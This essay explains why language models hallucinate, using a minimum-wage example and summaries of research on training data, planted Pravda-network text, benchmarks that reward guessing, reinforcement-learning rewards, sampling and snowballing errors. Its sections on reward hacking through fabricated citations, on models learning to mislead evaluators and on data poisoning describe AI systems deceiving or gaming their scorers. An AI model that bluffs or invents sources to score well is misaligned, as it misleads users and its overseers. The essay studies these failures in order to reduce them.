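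Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that in science, some unseen claims are much more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the share of training facts that appeared only once. The test answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. A higher share of one-off facts led to more correct discoveries, so the probability a model assigns to unseen statements can produce new true statements as well as false ones.

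Their analysis bounds the ratio of expected discoveries to expected errors. If, given the data, each claim in a set of unseen claims has a chance between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, the ratio for that set lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. When every claim has an even chance, the expected numbers of discoveries and errors are equal.

Some estimates of the minimum wage's effects are also more plausible than others. A model trained on a lot of labour economics should put much more probability on a 3.7% fall in teenage employment than on a 60% fall. Its unsupported figures will therefore tend to look reasonable, and one might even match a real estimate by luck, but the user would still have no source for it.

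### From birthdays to contested questions

None of these experiments used contested questions, so extending the argument to such questions is inference. The theorem for facts seen once does not apply to the general claim that a 10% rise in the minimum wage cuts teenage employment by 3.7%, because there is no agreed figure for that effect. It fits better with the claim that a particular study found 3.7%, because that claim can be checked against the study, and the figure is hard to work out from the study's title or date.

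Suppose the training text contains 300 passages of the form "a study found that a 10% rise cut teenage employment by X%", and they give 150 different figures, each in two passages. The model then has 300 examples of a percentage in that position, but only two of any particular percentage. It should therefore learn the form of the sentence much better than it learns which figure goes with which study.

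Now suppose that cautious passages outnumber these by 19 to 1. A calibrated model would make a specific claim of this kind about 5% of the time, and would then draw the figure from a wide range. That would look very much like the stray answer. (These are invented numbers, picked to match the example, so the match is not evidence.)

Adding more cautious text to the training data would make specific answers rarer but no more accurate. Kalai and colleagues allow for any number of "I don't know" answers in the training text, and the errors remain wherever the text also contains facts that appear only once.

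Kalai and colleagues themselves raise a serious difficulty with this account. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet most publications should appear several times in the training text rather than once, because authors list them on web pages and CVs and other papers cite them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may lie in the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

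Perhaps both explanations apply to answers about the minimum wage. Newspapers and later papers repeat the main result of a famous study many times, so a model that gets it wrong has stored it badly. But a figure for one age group in an appendix table may appear in only one document. Nobody could tell from an unsupported answer alone which explanation applies to it.

### Two heights for one mountain

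Sometimes a model has learned the rare answer rather than invented it, because the training text contains two competing values and the model learned both. A blogger's test of GPT-4o from around the start of 2025 is old by now, but it gives unusually direct evidence of this.

Mount Bartle Frere is the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. Sources long gave its height as 1,622 metres, but a GPS survey in 2016 found that it was 1,611. Some government websites still had the old figure when the blogger asked GPT-4o for the height 500 times at a temperature of 1. The model answered 1,611 metres 494 times and 1,622 metres 6 times.

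OpenAI's programming interface also returned the probabilities behind these answers. After "1,", the model gave "611" a probability of 99.3% and "622" 0.7%, leaving about 0.001% for everything else. A probability of 0.7% would produce three or four old answers in 500 on average, and six is within the range of chance. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, split the probability more evenly, with about 75% for the new height and 24% for the old one.

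With the birthday, the model had no good candidate and spread its guesses widely, while here it had two candidates and almost nothing else. All six rare answers were the same. They were specific but out of date rather than made up, and a person could find a source for them.

Small changes to the prompt could change which height a model gave. When the blogger put the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account" before the question, the probability of "622" rose from 0.7% to 67.9%. The sentence was unrelated to the mountain, but it made one of the two stored values more likely. Several models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, also gave the old height when asked for a table of Australian states and their highest points, although Gemini had rejected that height when asked about the mountain directly.

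The two heights still appear in newer machine-written text. LLMpedia is an online encyclopedia that language models write without looking anything up. Its article *Mount Bartle Frere* gives the height as 1,622 metres, while another of its articles, which calls the same mountain Bartle Frere, gives 1,611. Neither article mentions the other figure.

A contested question may have dozens of competing values rather than two, with no survey to show which is current. A model might learn a few well-known estimates and only vaguely remember other figures that it saw once or twice. If so, some of its rare, specific answers would be real minority findings and others would be inventions. The mountain test makes it plausible that some are real findings, but no one seems to have run a similar test on a question like the minimum wage.

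### Familiar associations against the evidence in a prompt

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) propose that common associations learned from training text can also override what the user tells a model. In one of their examples, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, although the car has to get there too.

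In their mathematical model, a prompt $z$ has a right answer $y^*$ and a tempting wrong one $y_s$. Each answer depends on its own pairing of a cue in the prompt with a task. Let $\pi^*$ and $\pi_s$ be how common the right and the misleading pairing are in the training text, and let $q^*$ and $q_s$ be how strongly each pairing leads to its answer. Under their assumptions,

$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\pi_s \, q_s}{\pi^* \, q^*}$$

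If the misleading pairing is much more common in training, the model gives the wrong answer. The main assumption is that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two cues, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hu and colleagues accept that stronger evidence in the prompt can change the result.

The paper's largest experiment used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both people, then added a fact that ruled one out. The models had only the two names to choose from, and their error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

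Many of these errors occurred even though the model gave the deciding facts correctly when Hu and colleagues asked about them separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little time to reason, answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Longer reasoning cut its overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, though Gemini did slightly worse with more reasoning.

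When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, errors almost disappeared, and six of the eight model settings made none. So the models could use evidence when all of it was in the prompt, but they had difficulty combining a fact in the prompt with facts from memory.

A second set of 500 everyday questions, similar to the car wash question, is a better test of whether models ignore information in the prompt, because the prompts included the constraint that determined the answer. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed these questions as traps, so the rates for ordinary requests are probably much lower.

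Hu and colleagues could not check whether frequency in the training text caused the errors, because they had no access to that text. They did check whether models preferred the more famous scientist, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views, article length and links. GPT-5.2, with longer reasoning, erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two (8.2% of cases) than in the other cases (13.5%). They conclude that more specific associations, such as between a person and a prize, must be responsible. That may be right, but the frequency explanation has not been tested directly.

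If the explanation holds for contested topics, a user could paste in a study that found no job losses and still get the more familiar claim that minimum wages destroy jobs. The experiment with full profiles gives some reason to think this would be uncommon when the pasted text is clear and complete.

### Text planted to influence models

Training text can mislead models by accident, but people can also publish text in the hope that models will learn from it. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Researchers disagree about how much it affects chatbots, partly because its pages can reach an answer in two ways.

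If the pages were in a model's training text, the model could repeat their claims without looking anything up. A chatbot with live web search may instead find a page while answering and summarize it, even if it wasn't in the training text. An audit with search on can't distinguish between these causes. A fairer test would be to ask the same model the same question with search on and off. If the false claim appeared only with search on, training would be an unlikely cause. A claim first published after the model's training data ends would also point to search.

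Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of error, and note that models have repeated mistakes from their training text. They cite a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine* on the vulnerability of medical language models to data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It would presumably do less about an obscure claim that no developer had thought to correct.

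Planted text should have the most effect on topics with little other text. Fifty planted pages would be 0.1% of 50,000 pages about the minimum wage, but half the pages about a minor local politician if there were only fifty genuine ones. A model's probabilities don't follow these shares exactly, but the difference between the two cases is large enough to matter.

Repetition in the training data should also affect which answers a model gives. Miao and Kearns found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false output by up to 40%, because the model concentrated its probability on what it had seen more often. Their repeated examples were true, but repeating a false claim would presumably make the model more likely to produce that claim for the same reason. Developers commonly remove duplicates from training data, which protects somewhat against exact copies but less against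 many rewordings of one story.

Repeating the question would also distinguish a planted claim from an invented birthday. Because the planted pages all make the same claim, the model should give the same false detail whenever the claim comes up, as GPT-4o did with the old height of the mountain. Planting is a far-fetched explanation for the stray minimum-wage answer, because there is a huge amount of genuine text on the subject, and much of it already contains percentages that an assistant could garble without planted pages.

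## How later training rewards specific answers

After pretraining, a model may still invent precise details, and developers can use post-training to make this less likely. Post-training usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from people's or other models' judgments about which answers are better. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Whether these stages teach a model to admit ignorance depends on what the examples contain and which answers score well.

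### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.1 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being correct is above zero, so abstaining is never the best policy on such a test. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, and note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

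Standard question-answering tests compare each answer with a reference at one level of detail, so they penalize correct but less specific answers and may give them no credit. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes earlier work on this problem by Yona and colleagues, who also found that models tend to be too specific.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks for science, mathematics, programming and other tasks. Nine of them score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains an invented detail. Four of the ten use a language model to grade answers, and it may sometimes accept a wrong bluff.

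The remedy they propose is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model does best by following the instruction.

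| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score, 10% chance of being right | Average score, 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want developers to build these penalties into the main benchmarks, because another specialized hallucination test would have little effect alongside the many tests that reward guessing. They also want developers to state the threshold openly. A single model could then do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas if the penalty were unstated, the best model would depend on which penalty the examiner had chosen. In the paper, they do not train a model under such scoring to see whether it invents less.

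Test scores can affect a model indirectly, when developers choose between versions by their benchmark results. Reinforcement learning can also use right-or-wrong scores directly as the reward. One common method, group relative policy optimization, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

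Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Suppose a group of twenty answers contains ten that say "I don't know" and ten guesses, one of them right. The right guess gets +4.36, and each of the other nineteen answers gets −0.23, whether it is a wrong guess or an honest abstention. The guesses therefore average +0.23 and the abstentions −0.23, so training favours guessing even though nine of the ten guesses were wrong. The model also learns the right answer to that question, but it may carry over only the habit of guessing to new questions.

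A web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention when the search finds nothing. This argument applies only indirectly to contested questions, which have no answer key. But a test can grade questions about what a particular study found, and a model that learns to guess on those may also cite a study when nobody asked for one.

### What raters reward

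For questions without an answer key, developers depend more on raters. Goren and colleagues report that the guidelines for several conversational systems led annotators to prefer specific responses, citing, for example, a 2020 paper by Adiwardana and colleagues on a human-like chatbot. They also say that some work on factual questions gave similar instructions to human raters and to language models acting as judges. This evidence about the instructions is second-hand, and it does not measure how much they led any model to invent details.

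Raters sometimes prefer less specific answers. When Goren and colleagues rewrote answers to make the uncertain claims less specific, human and model judges generally preferred the new versions, though the strength of the preference varied with the model that had written the original answers.

Some ratings may not express a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100, rating models' answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms. When the same person had scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

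The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of its seven pairs of requests differed enough in meaning for one request to deserve a higher score. For the three pairs that meant the same, 16.7% of the ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

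PRISM has an example closer to the minimum-wage question. A model gave a neutral answer when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same annotator scored that answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could look either balanced or evasive. Raters could presumably react either way to an assistant that says the evidence on the minimum wage is mixed.

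Collecting more ratings would not necessarily average out the inconsistency. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

The results of Ghafouri and colleagues suggest one way a preference among raters for confident or detailed answers could matter more than it should. If ratings of caution vary from day to day while ratings of something easy to see, such as a list of sources, stay steady, a model trained on those ratings will learn more about listing sources than about being cautious. This is an inference that would need an experiment to test, and the study did not test whether raters have such a preference.

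### Fake citations at different stages of training

The stray minimum-wage answer cites a study that nobody can find. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) investigated whether post-training encourages such citations. Reward hacking means doing well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. An answer with fake sources might do this if the people or software scoring it never check whether the sources exist. Naboulsi publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before questioning any model.

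The 900 questions were divided equally between US federal case law, academic research and medicine. Within each field, there were equal numbers of three kinds:

- questions about well-known works or cases
- questions about real but obscure ones, with 2 to 49 citations
- questions for which no correct citation exists

Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the obscure works. A model is unlikely to remember them but can't rule out that they exist, so it should be most prone to inventing answers about them.

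The main analysis used twelve checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training. They came from two sizes of Llama 3.1 and from OLMo 2, each at four stages: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and in its final form. Every checkpoint answered every question under four sets of instructions, for a total of 43,200 answers. Software looked up the citations in legal and academic databases, and a language model with web search checked any that the databases had not confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation.

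#### The effect of asking for sources

A request for at least two citations had opposite effects on the models before and after post-training:

| | Question alone | With a request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| After post-training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points overall and by at least 42 points in each of the three fields. The overall difference was 33.5 points before Naboulsi corrected for fake citations that the database check had wrongly accepted.

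Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The post-trained models then fabricated in about 45% of answers, roughly 28 percentage points less than when asked for citations. This suggests that, at least in these models, asking for sources increases fabrication beyond its effect on length. An earlier pilot on one small commercial model had found a slight difference in the opposite direction.

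Models rarely cited anything before post-training, so their low figures don't show that they were more careful. The pretrained OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, and the overall difference fell to 41.5 points. One of them, the pretrained Qwen2.5-72B, behaved much like a post-trained model, going from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations. Naboulsi has no explanation for this exception.

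Part of the effect comes from citing more, because an answer with four citations has more chances to include a fake than an answer with one. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio in the fifteen checkpoints from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no effect.

If these results carry over to the minimum-wage question, a user who adds "please cite a study" will see invented studies more than 5% of the time. Telling the model that admitting uncertainty is better than guessing may help. With that instruction, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%.

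#### The rise during training and the prediction that failed

On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fake citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% in the final models. Most of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Across all the questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times the pretrained level by then and 17 times that level after preference training. They did not rise further in the last stage.

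This timing is hard to explain if rewards are the cause, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers and uses no rewards. The examples may cite works the model had not already learned about, which would train it to produce citations whether or not it has learned any relevant ones. Kalai and colleagues mention a related result by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucination and later increased it. Naboulsi did not examine the fine-tuning examples.

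Fabrication did not rise significantly faster on obscure works than on famous ones. With twelve checkpoints, the odds ratio for the extra rise per stage was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), and the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance rose to 83%, and the odds ratio fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the predicted direction. The prediction failed, and the evidence now leans against it. Post-training seems to have encouraged citation in general, including on questions where a genuine source was easy to find.

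Ordinary instruction-following could explain this, since a post-trained model asked for two citations will supply two. Naboulsi did not change the reward during training and compare the resulting models, as would be needed to show that the reward causes fabrication.

Naboulsi tested whether a careless scorer would favour the post-trained answers, using a simple classifier based on only four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and the publications looked. The classifier scored the final OLMo 2 model's answer higher than the pretrained model's in 85.8% of pairs. This fell to 51.6%, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations, so the difference came mainly from the citation count. The test involved no human raters, but a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which Naboulsi calls the closest earlier result, found that models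 trained on human feedback can learn to mislead evaluators without anyone intending it.

In one experiment, a classifier trained on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter model distinguished fake from real citations with a score of 0.886 (chance is 0.5). A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on the citations. The activations therefore contained some information about which citations were fake, though this doesn't show that the model represented them as fake.

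#### How far the results can be trusted

The models were all publicly downloadable and had between 8 and 72 billion parameters. Naboulsi makes no claim about the largest commercial systems, which may behave differently. In a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues, which Naboulsi cites, frontier models abstained on up to 27.3% of science problems when the instructions discouraged shortcuts and allowed abstention.

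The absolute rates are uncertain too. Naboulsi alone labelled 150 citations by hand to check the automatic judge. The judge identified 78% of the fakes, and about 22% of the citations it labelled fake were real. It also became more likely to label citations fake partway through the work. Tests found no sign that this shift affected some training stages more than others, so the comparisons between stages are more reliable than the percentages.

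Each model answered each prompt once, with random sampling turned off. The study therefore shows how often a model's single answer included a fake source, but not whether the same source would appear again.

### Training models to reason

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models in which only one model in each pair had this training. The reasoning models hallucinated more on three benchmarks. Li and Ng then examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly but its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got wrong. They traced most of DeepSeek-R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning.

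The six pairs are weaker evidence against reinforcement learning itself than their number suggests, because in four of them the reasoning model learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1 and did not go through large-scale reinforcement learning of its own. One of the benchmarks also asked models to choose between two given answers, so it measured poor judgment more than made-up answers.

Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation for a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, then in the simplest form of reinforcement learning only a fraction $p$ of its attempts produce any training signal. The variance of that signal, relative to the square of its mean, is

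$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For $p = 1\%$ this is 99. Most attempts teach the model nothing and a rare one changes it a lot, which makes training unstable. The model has to keep trying varied answers to find correct ones, and Li and Ng argue that this variety raises the risk of hallucination. A model can also get stuck if it always gives the same wrong answer, because it always scores 0 and nothing pushes it towards a different one. Comparing answers within a group doesn't help when they all have the same score.

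This analysis gives plausible causes but does not show that they produced the errors on the benchmarks. Reasoning can also prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" every time, while DeepSeek-R1 counts them reliably because it spells the word out letter by letter.

Among more recent models, longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not Gemini on Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists. That experiment varied how long the models reasoned, not how developers had trained them. A direct test would compare the same model before and after its reasoning training, but outsiders can rarely get both versions of a commercial model.

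The choice of reward seems to matter more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen3 reasoning models with a different reward rule. Software retrieved documents from the web, and an answer received a reward of 1 if it didn't contradict the documents and 0 if it did. Because "I don't know" contradicts nothing, it received the same reward as a correct answer.

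For the larger of the two models, wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model abstained more often. It kept most of its accuracy when the researchers told it to make its best guess. In longer answers, the rate of false claims fell by 39.3%, and the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same.

Under this rule, an invented 2016 study of 14 counties in the minimum-wage example might receive full reward, because there may be no document that contradicts it. Li and Ng's remedy is to score each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the evidence supports it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. An invented study would probably score 0, which is at least lower than the score for a real one.

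### How guesses can become rarer but sound more certain

Post-training may make unsupported answers less common and also make the remaining ones more convincing. The objective that Chen and colleagues use shows how both can happen. It rewards good answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of an answer $y$ would be

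$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $\beta$ is 0.5, and that raters like caution best but prefer a figure with a source to an admitted guess:

| Answer about the minimum wage | Before | Reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|
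| The evidence is mixed | 60% | 2 | 95.1% |
| A figure, attributed to a study | 20% | 1 | 4.3% |
| A figure, with a warning that it is a guess | 20% | 0 | 0.6% |

After training, unsupported figures fall from 40% of answers to about 5%. The share of these figures that come with a warning also falls, from half to about one in eight. An answer that still contained an invented figure would usually cite a study for it.

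Real training does not reach this optimum. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.003 or less and stop training if the model's other abilities suffer, so the formula is a guide to the direction of change but not its size.

Direct evidence for either half of this account is limited. *Artificial Hivemind* found that a model's repeated answers are similar, which is consistent with post-training narrowing its range but doesn't show that post-training is the cause. Any narrowing is probably uneven, since the chat version of Llama 3 that Moore and colleagues tested was more consistent than the pretrained version on some topics and less consistent on others. GPT-4's calibration declined after reinforcement learning, but this was measured on multiple-choice questions, where the model picks a letter, so it is weak evidence about how certain the model sounds in prose.

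In the illustration, the reward depends on whether an answer names a study, not on which figure it gives. Training would then leave the relative frequencies of 3.7%, 2.1% and 5.4% unchanged, and which one a user sees would still depend on chance.

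## How sampling, hidden instructions and software faults produce a different answer

A trained model assigns a probability to every answer it could give. The answer a user gets then depends on a random draw, any text the software adds to the question, and the machines that do the calculation. If the stray minimum-wage answer came from the draw, further requests should produce similar answers at a roughly constant rate. A changed instruction or a fault might instead produce many of them, but only for a few hours or a few users.

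### Temperature and top-p

Before the software picks a token, it can adjust the model's probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If one token has a probability of 1% and its only alternative has 99%, then at a temperature of 0.5 the formula squares both numbers and rescales them, which lowers the 1% to about 0.01%. A temperature of 1.5 would instead raise the 1% to about 4.5%. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

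In the invented case, firm openings had 5% of the probability. If a single token decided between a firm opening and a cautious one, a temperature of 0.5 would cut firm answers to about one in 360, and a temperature of 1.5 would raise them to about one in eight.

Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose total probability reaches a cutoff, and draws only from that group. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, a cutoff of 0.95 excludes the 1% token because the first token reaches the cutoff by itself. A cutoff of 0.999 keeps both. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an account of faults in its Claude service, gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical cutoffs, which allow fairly rare tokens to be drawn.

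Neither setting has much effect when the options are about equally likely. If all 365 possible birthdays were equally likely, changing the temperature would leave them equally likely (except at 0, where the software would have to pick one), and a cutoff of 0.95 would still allow 347 of them. Cautious settings can therefore make an assistant less likely to begin a sentence about an exact number of lost jobs, but once it has begun one, they may do little to narrow the choice of number. They also suppress correct answers that are rare.

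### Small chances over a long answer

A long answer gives the draw many opportunities to depart from the usual text. If the chance of a departure is $q$ at each of $n$ tokens, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each of 300 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being an unusual choice, the chance of at least one unusual choice is about 26%. The chances are not really independent, but the calculation shows why a long answer can contain something unusual even when each step was very likely to go the usual way.

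Most departures change only the wording. After "The evidence is", a model might continue with "mixed", "divided" or "inconclusive", and the rest of the answer would be much the same. But if a comma rather than a full stop follows "mixed", the sentence could continue "with one 2016 study finding", and the model would then have to supply a finding. If one departure in twenty changed the content in this way, the chance of at least one such change in the 300 tokens would be about 1.5%.

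### Tokens where answers divide

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for tokens that change a model's final answer. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question at a temperature of 0. At each position in that answer, they then substituted every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% (up to ten) and had the model finish the answer 30 times from each one. A second model extracted the final answer from each completion, and the researchers used these to estimate the probability of each final answer at every point in the text. The procedure used about a million tokens per question.

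In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th, the model began the name "Mia Sara", and from there almost every continuation gave Mia Sara as the final answer. Sara was born on 19 June 1967. The model then credited her with a film she was not in. Without that credit, she would not have fit the rest of the question.

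Always taking the most probable token produced the wrong name, but the right name would have appeared most often across many sampled complete answers. A temperature of 0 therefore makes the answer repeatable, or nearly so, but not necessarily the model's most common one.

In one physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives 8.9 m/s², the correct answer. For the first digit of its answer, the token "9" then had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, and the model wrote 9.8 m/s². That is the familiar value for gravity on Earth, which may be why "9" was more likely. Sometimes the deciding token looked trivial. The answer to one word problem depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

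Bigelow and colleagues tested answers to about 30 questions from each of seven tasks for abrupt changes in the odds. They found at least one such change in 63% of answers to a letter puzzle, in 27% to 43% of answers on the four mathematics and general-knowledge tasks, in 7% of short stories and in none of the answers about coin flips.

They also estimated the chance that a sampled answer would avoid every token that sharply shifts the odds. If $h(t)$ is the combined probability of such tokens at position $t$, the chance of getting through an answer of $T$ tokens is

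$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(1 - h(t)\bigr)$$

(The formula printed in the paper is different, but it would make the chance rise as the answer went on, and the paper's plots show the chance falling.) The average for each task was between 13% and 33%. In most cases, then, the model had a good chance of switching at some point to a different set of likely answers, usually through many small risks and a few large ones.

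With only 30 continuations per token, some apparent changes could be noise. If the model gives an answer half the time, its measured frequency in a sample of that size would typically be off by about nine percentage points. The follow-up study, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), used 200 continuations at each position on 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 for a couple of them. Most of the jitter disappeared. The odds stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, with sharp changes at a few points. The remaining noise was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of continuations, as it should be if it comes from sampling alone.

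This suggests that text generation is less chaotic than the first study described. Both studies support the idea that a few tokens matter a great deal and most hardly matter. The newer study used two 8-billion-parameter models, and its outcomes were the letters of multiple-choice answers. Neither study covers a contested question, where the relevant outcome might be whether the answer contains an unsupported figure. The same method would work there, because the second model could check each continuation for a percentage or a named study.

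The first paper compares this with human speech. A person who means to tell a story about a hotel and says "hole" will usually correct the word, while a model may go on to tell a story about a hole. The researchers suggest that people plan roughly what they will say, whereas a model may decide token by token. They make an exception for models with hidden reasoning, where the deciding token could come in the reasoning and the visible answer would show no sign that it might have gone another way.

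### How one unsupported claim leads to another

In the Mia Sara example, one false claim led to a second. Zhang, Press and colleagues studied this effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), using three sets of questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then gave an explanation with at least one false claim. When the researchers asked each model about its mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could often have avoided the false claims, but the wrong answer already in the text made a false explanation the more natural continuation.

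Something similar could explain why the stray minimum-wage answer has so many details. After a model writes a figure, it is likely to add a source, along with a year and a place. A model is therefore more likely to invent a figure, a date and a number of counties together than it would be if it produced each one independently.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how the effect changes with the size of the model. Four Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, wrote long factual answers on several hundred topics. A Claude model with web search split the answers into claims and labelled each one as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared how often a claim was unsupported when the one before it was supported and when it was not:

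| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Chakrabarti concludes from the rising ratio that mistakes snowball faster in bigger models, but the difference in percentage points barely changes from 1.7 billion parameters upwards. The ratio keeps rising mainly because the first column keeps falling. In the smallest model, the ratio could not have gone above 1.35, because 74% times 1.35 is about 100%. The biggest of the four models made the fewest unsupported claims in both columns.

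On these topics, the share of supported claims across whole answers rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for one with 32 billion parameters. The share of unsupported claims increased between the start and end of an answer, from about 11% to roughly 28% for the larger model and from about 63% to 72% for the smallest. A user would therefore still be better off with the larger model, although the end of a long answer is less reliable than the beginning.

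The table covers only answers that contained both kinds of claim, which keeps very easy and very hard topics from distorting the comparison. But difficulty can still vary within one answer. If a model has learned little about a scientist's prizes, it may make four errors in a row about them without the first causing the others.

To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti used a larger model to guide the choice of tokens after the first unsupported claim. Where the two models' probabilities differed a lot, the software lowered the probability of tokens on which their disagreement was far from the average, while keeping that average fixed. At the best setting for each model, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters and that missing knowledge is not the only cause of the errors. It is weaker evidence about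 snowballing, because the procedure leaves the first unsupported claim in place and adds information from a stronger model. Chakrabarti calls the result an upper limit on what a practical method could achieve.

Lowering the temperature did not remove the effect. In a smaller test with 32 prompts, the ratio stayed above 1 for every model at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. At a temperature of 0, it was 1.43 for the smallest model and 1.79 for the largest, though the highest value, 2.14, came from a mid-sized model. A random draw may start a run of errors, but the run can continue without random sampling.

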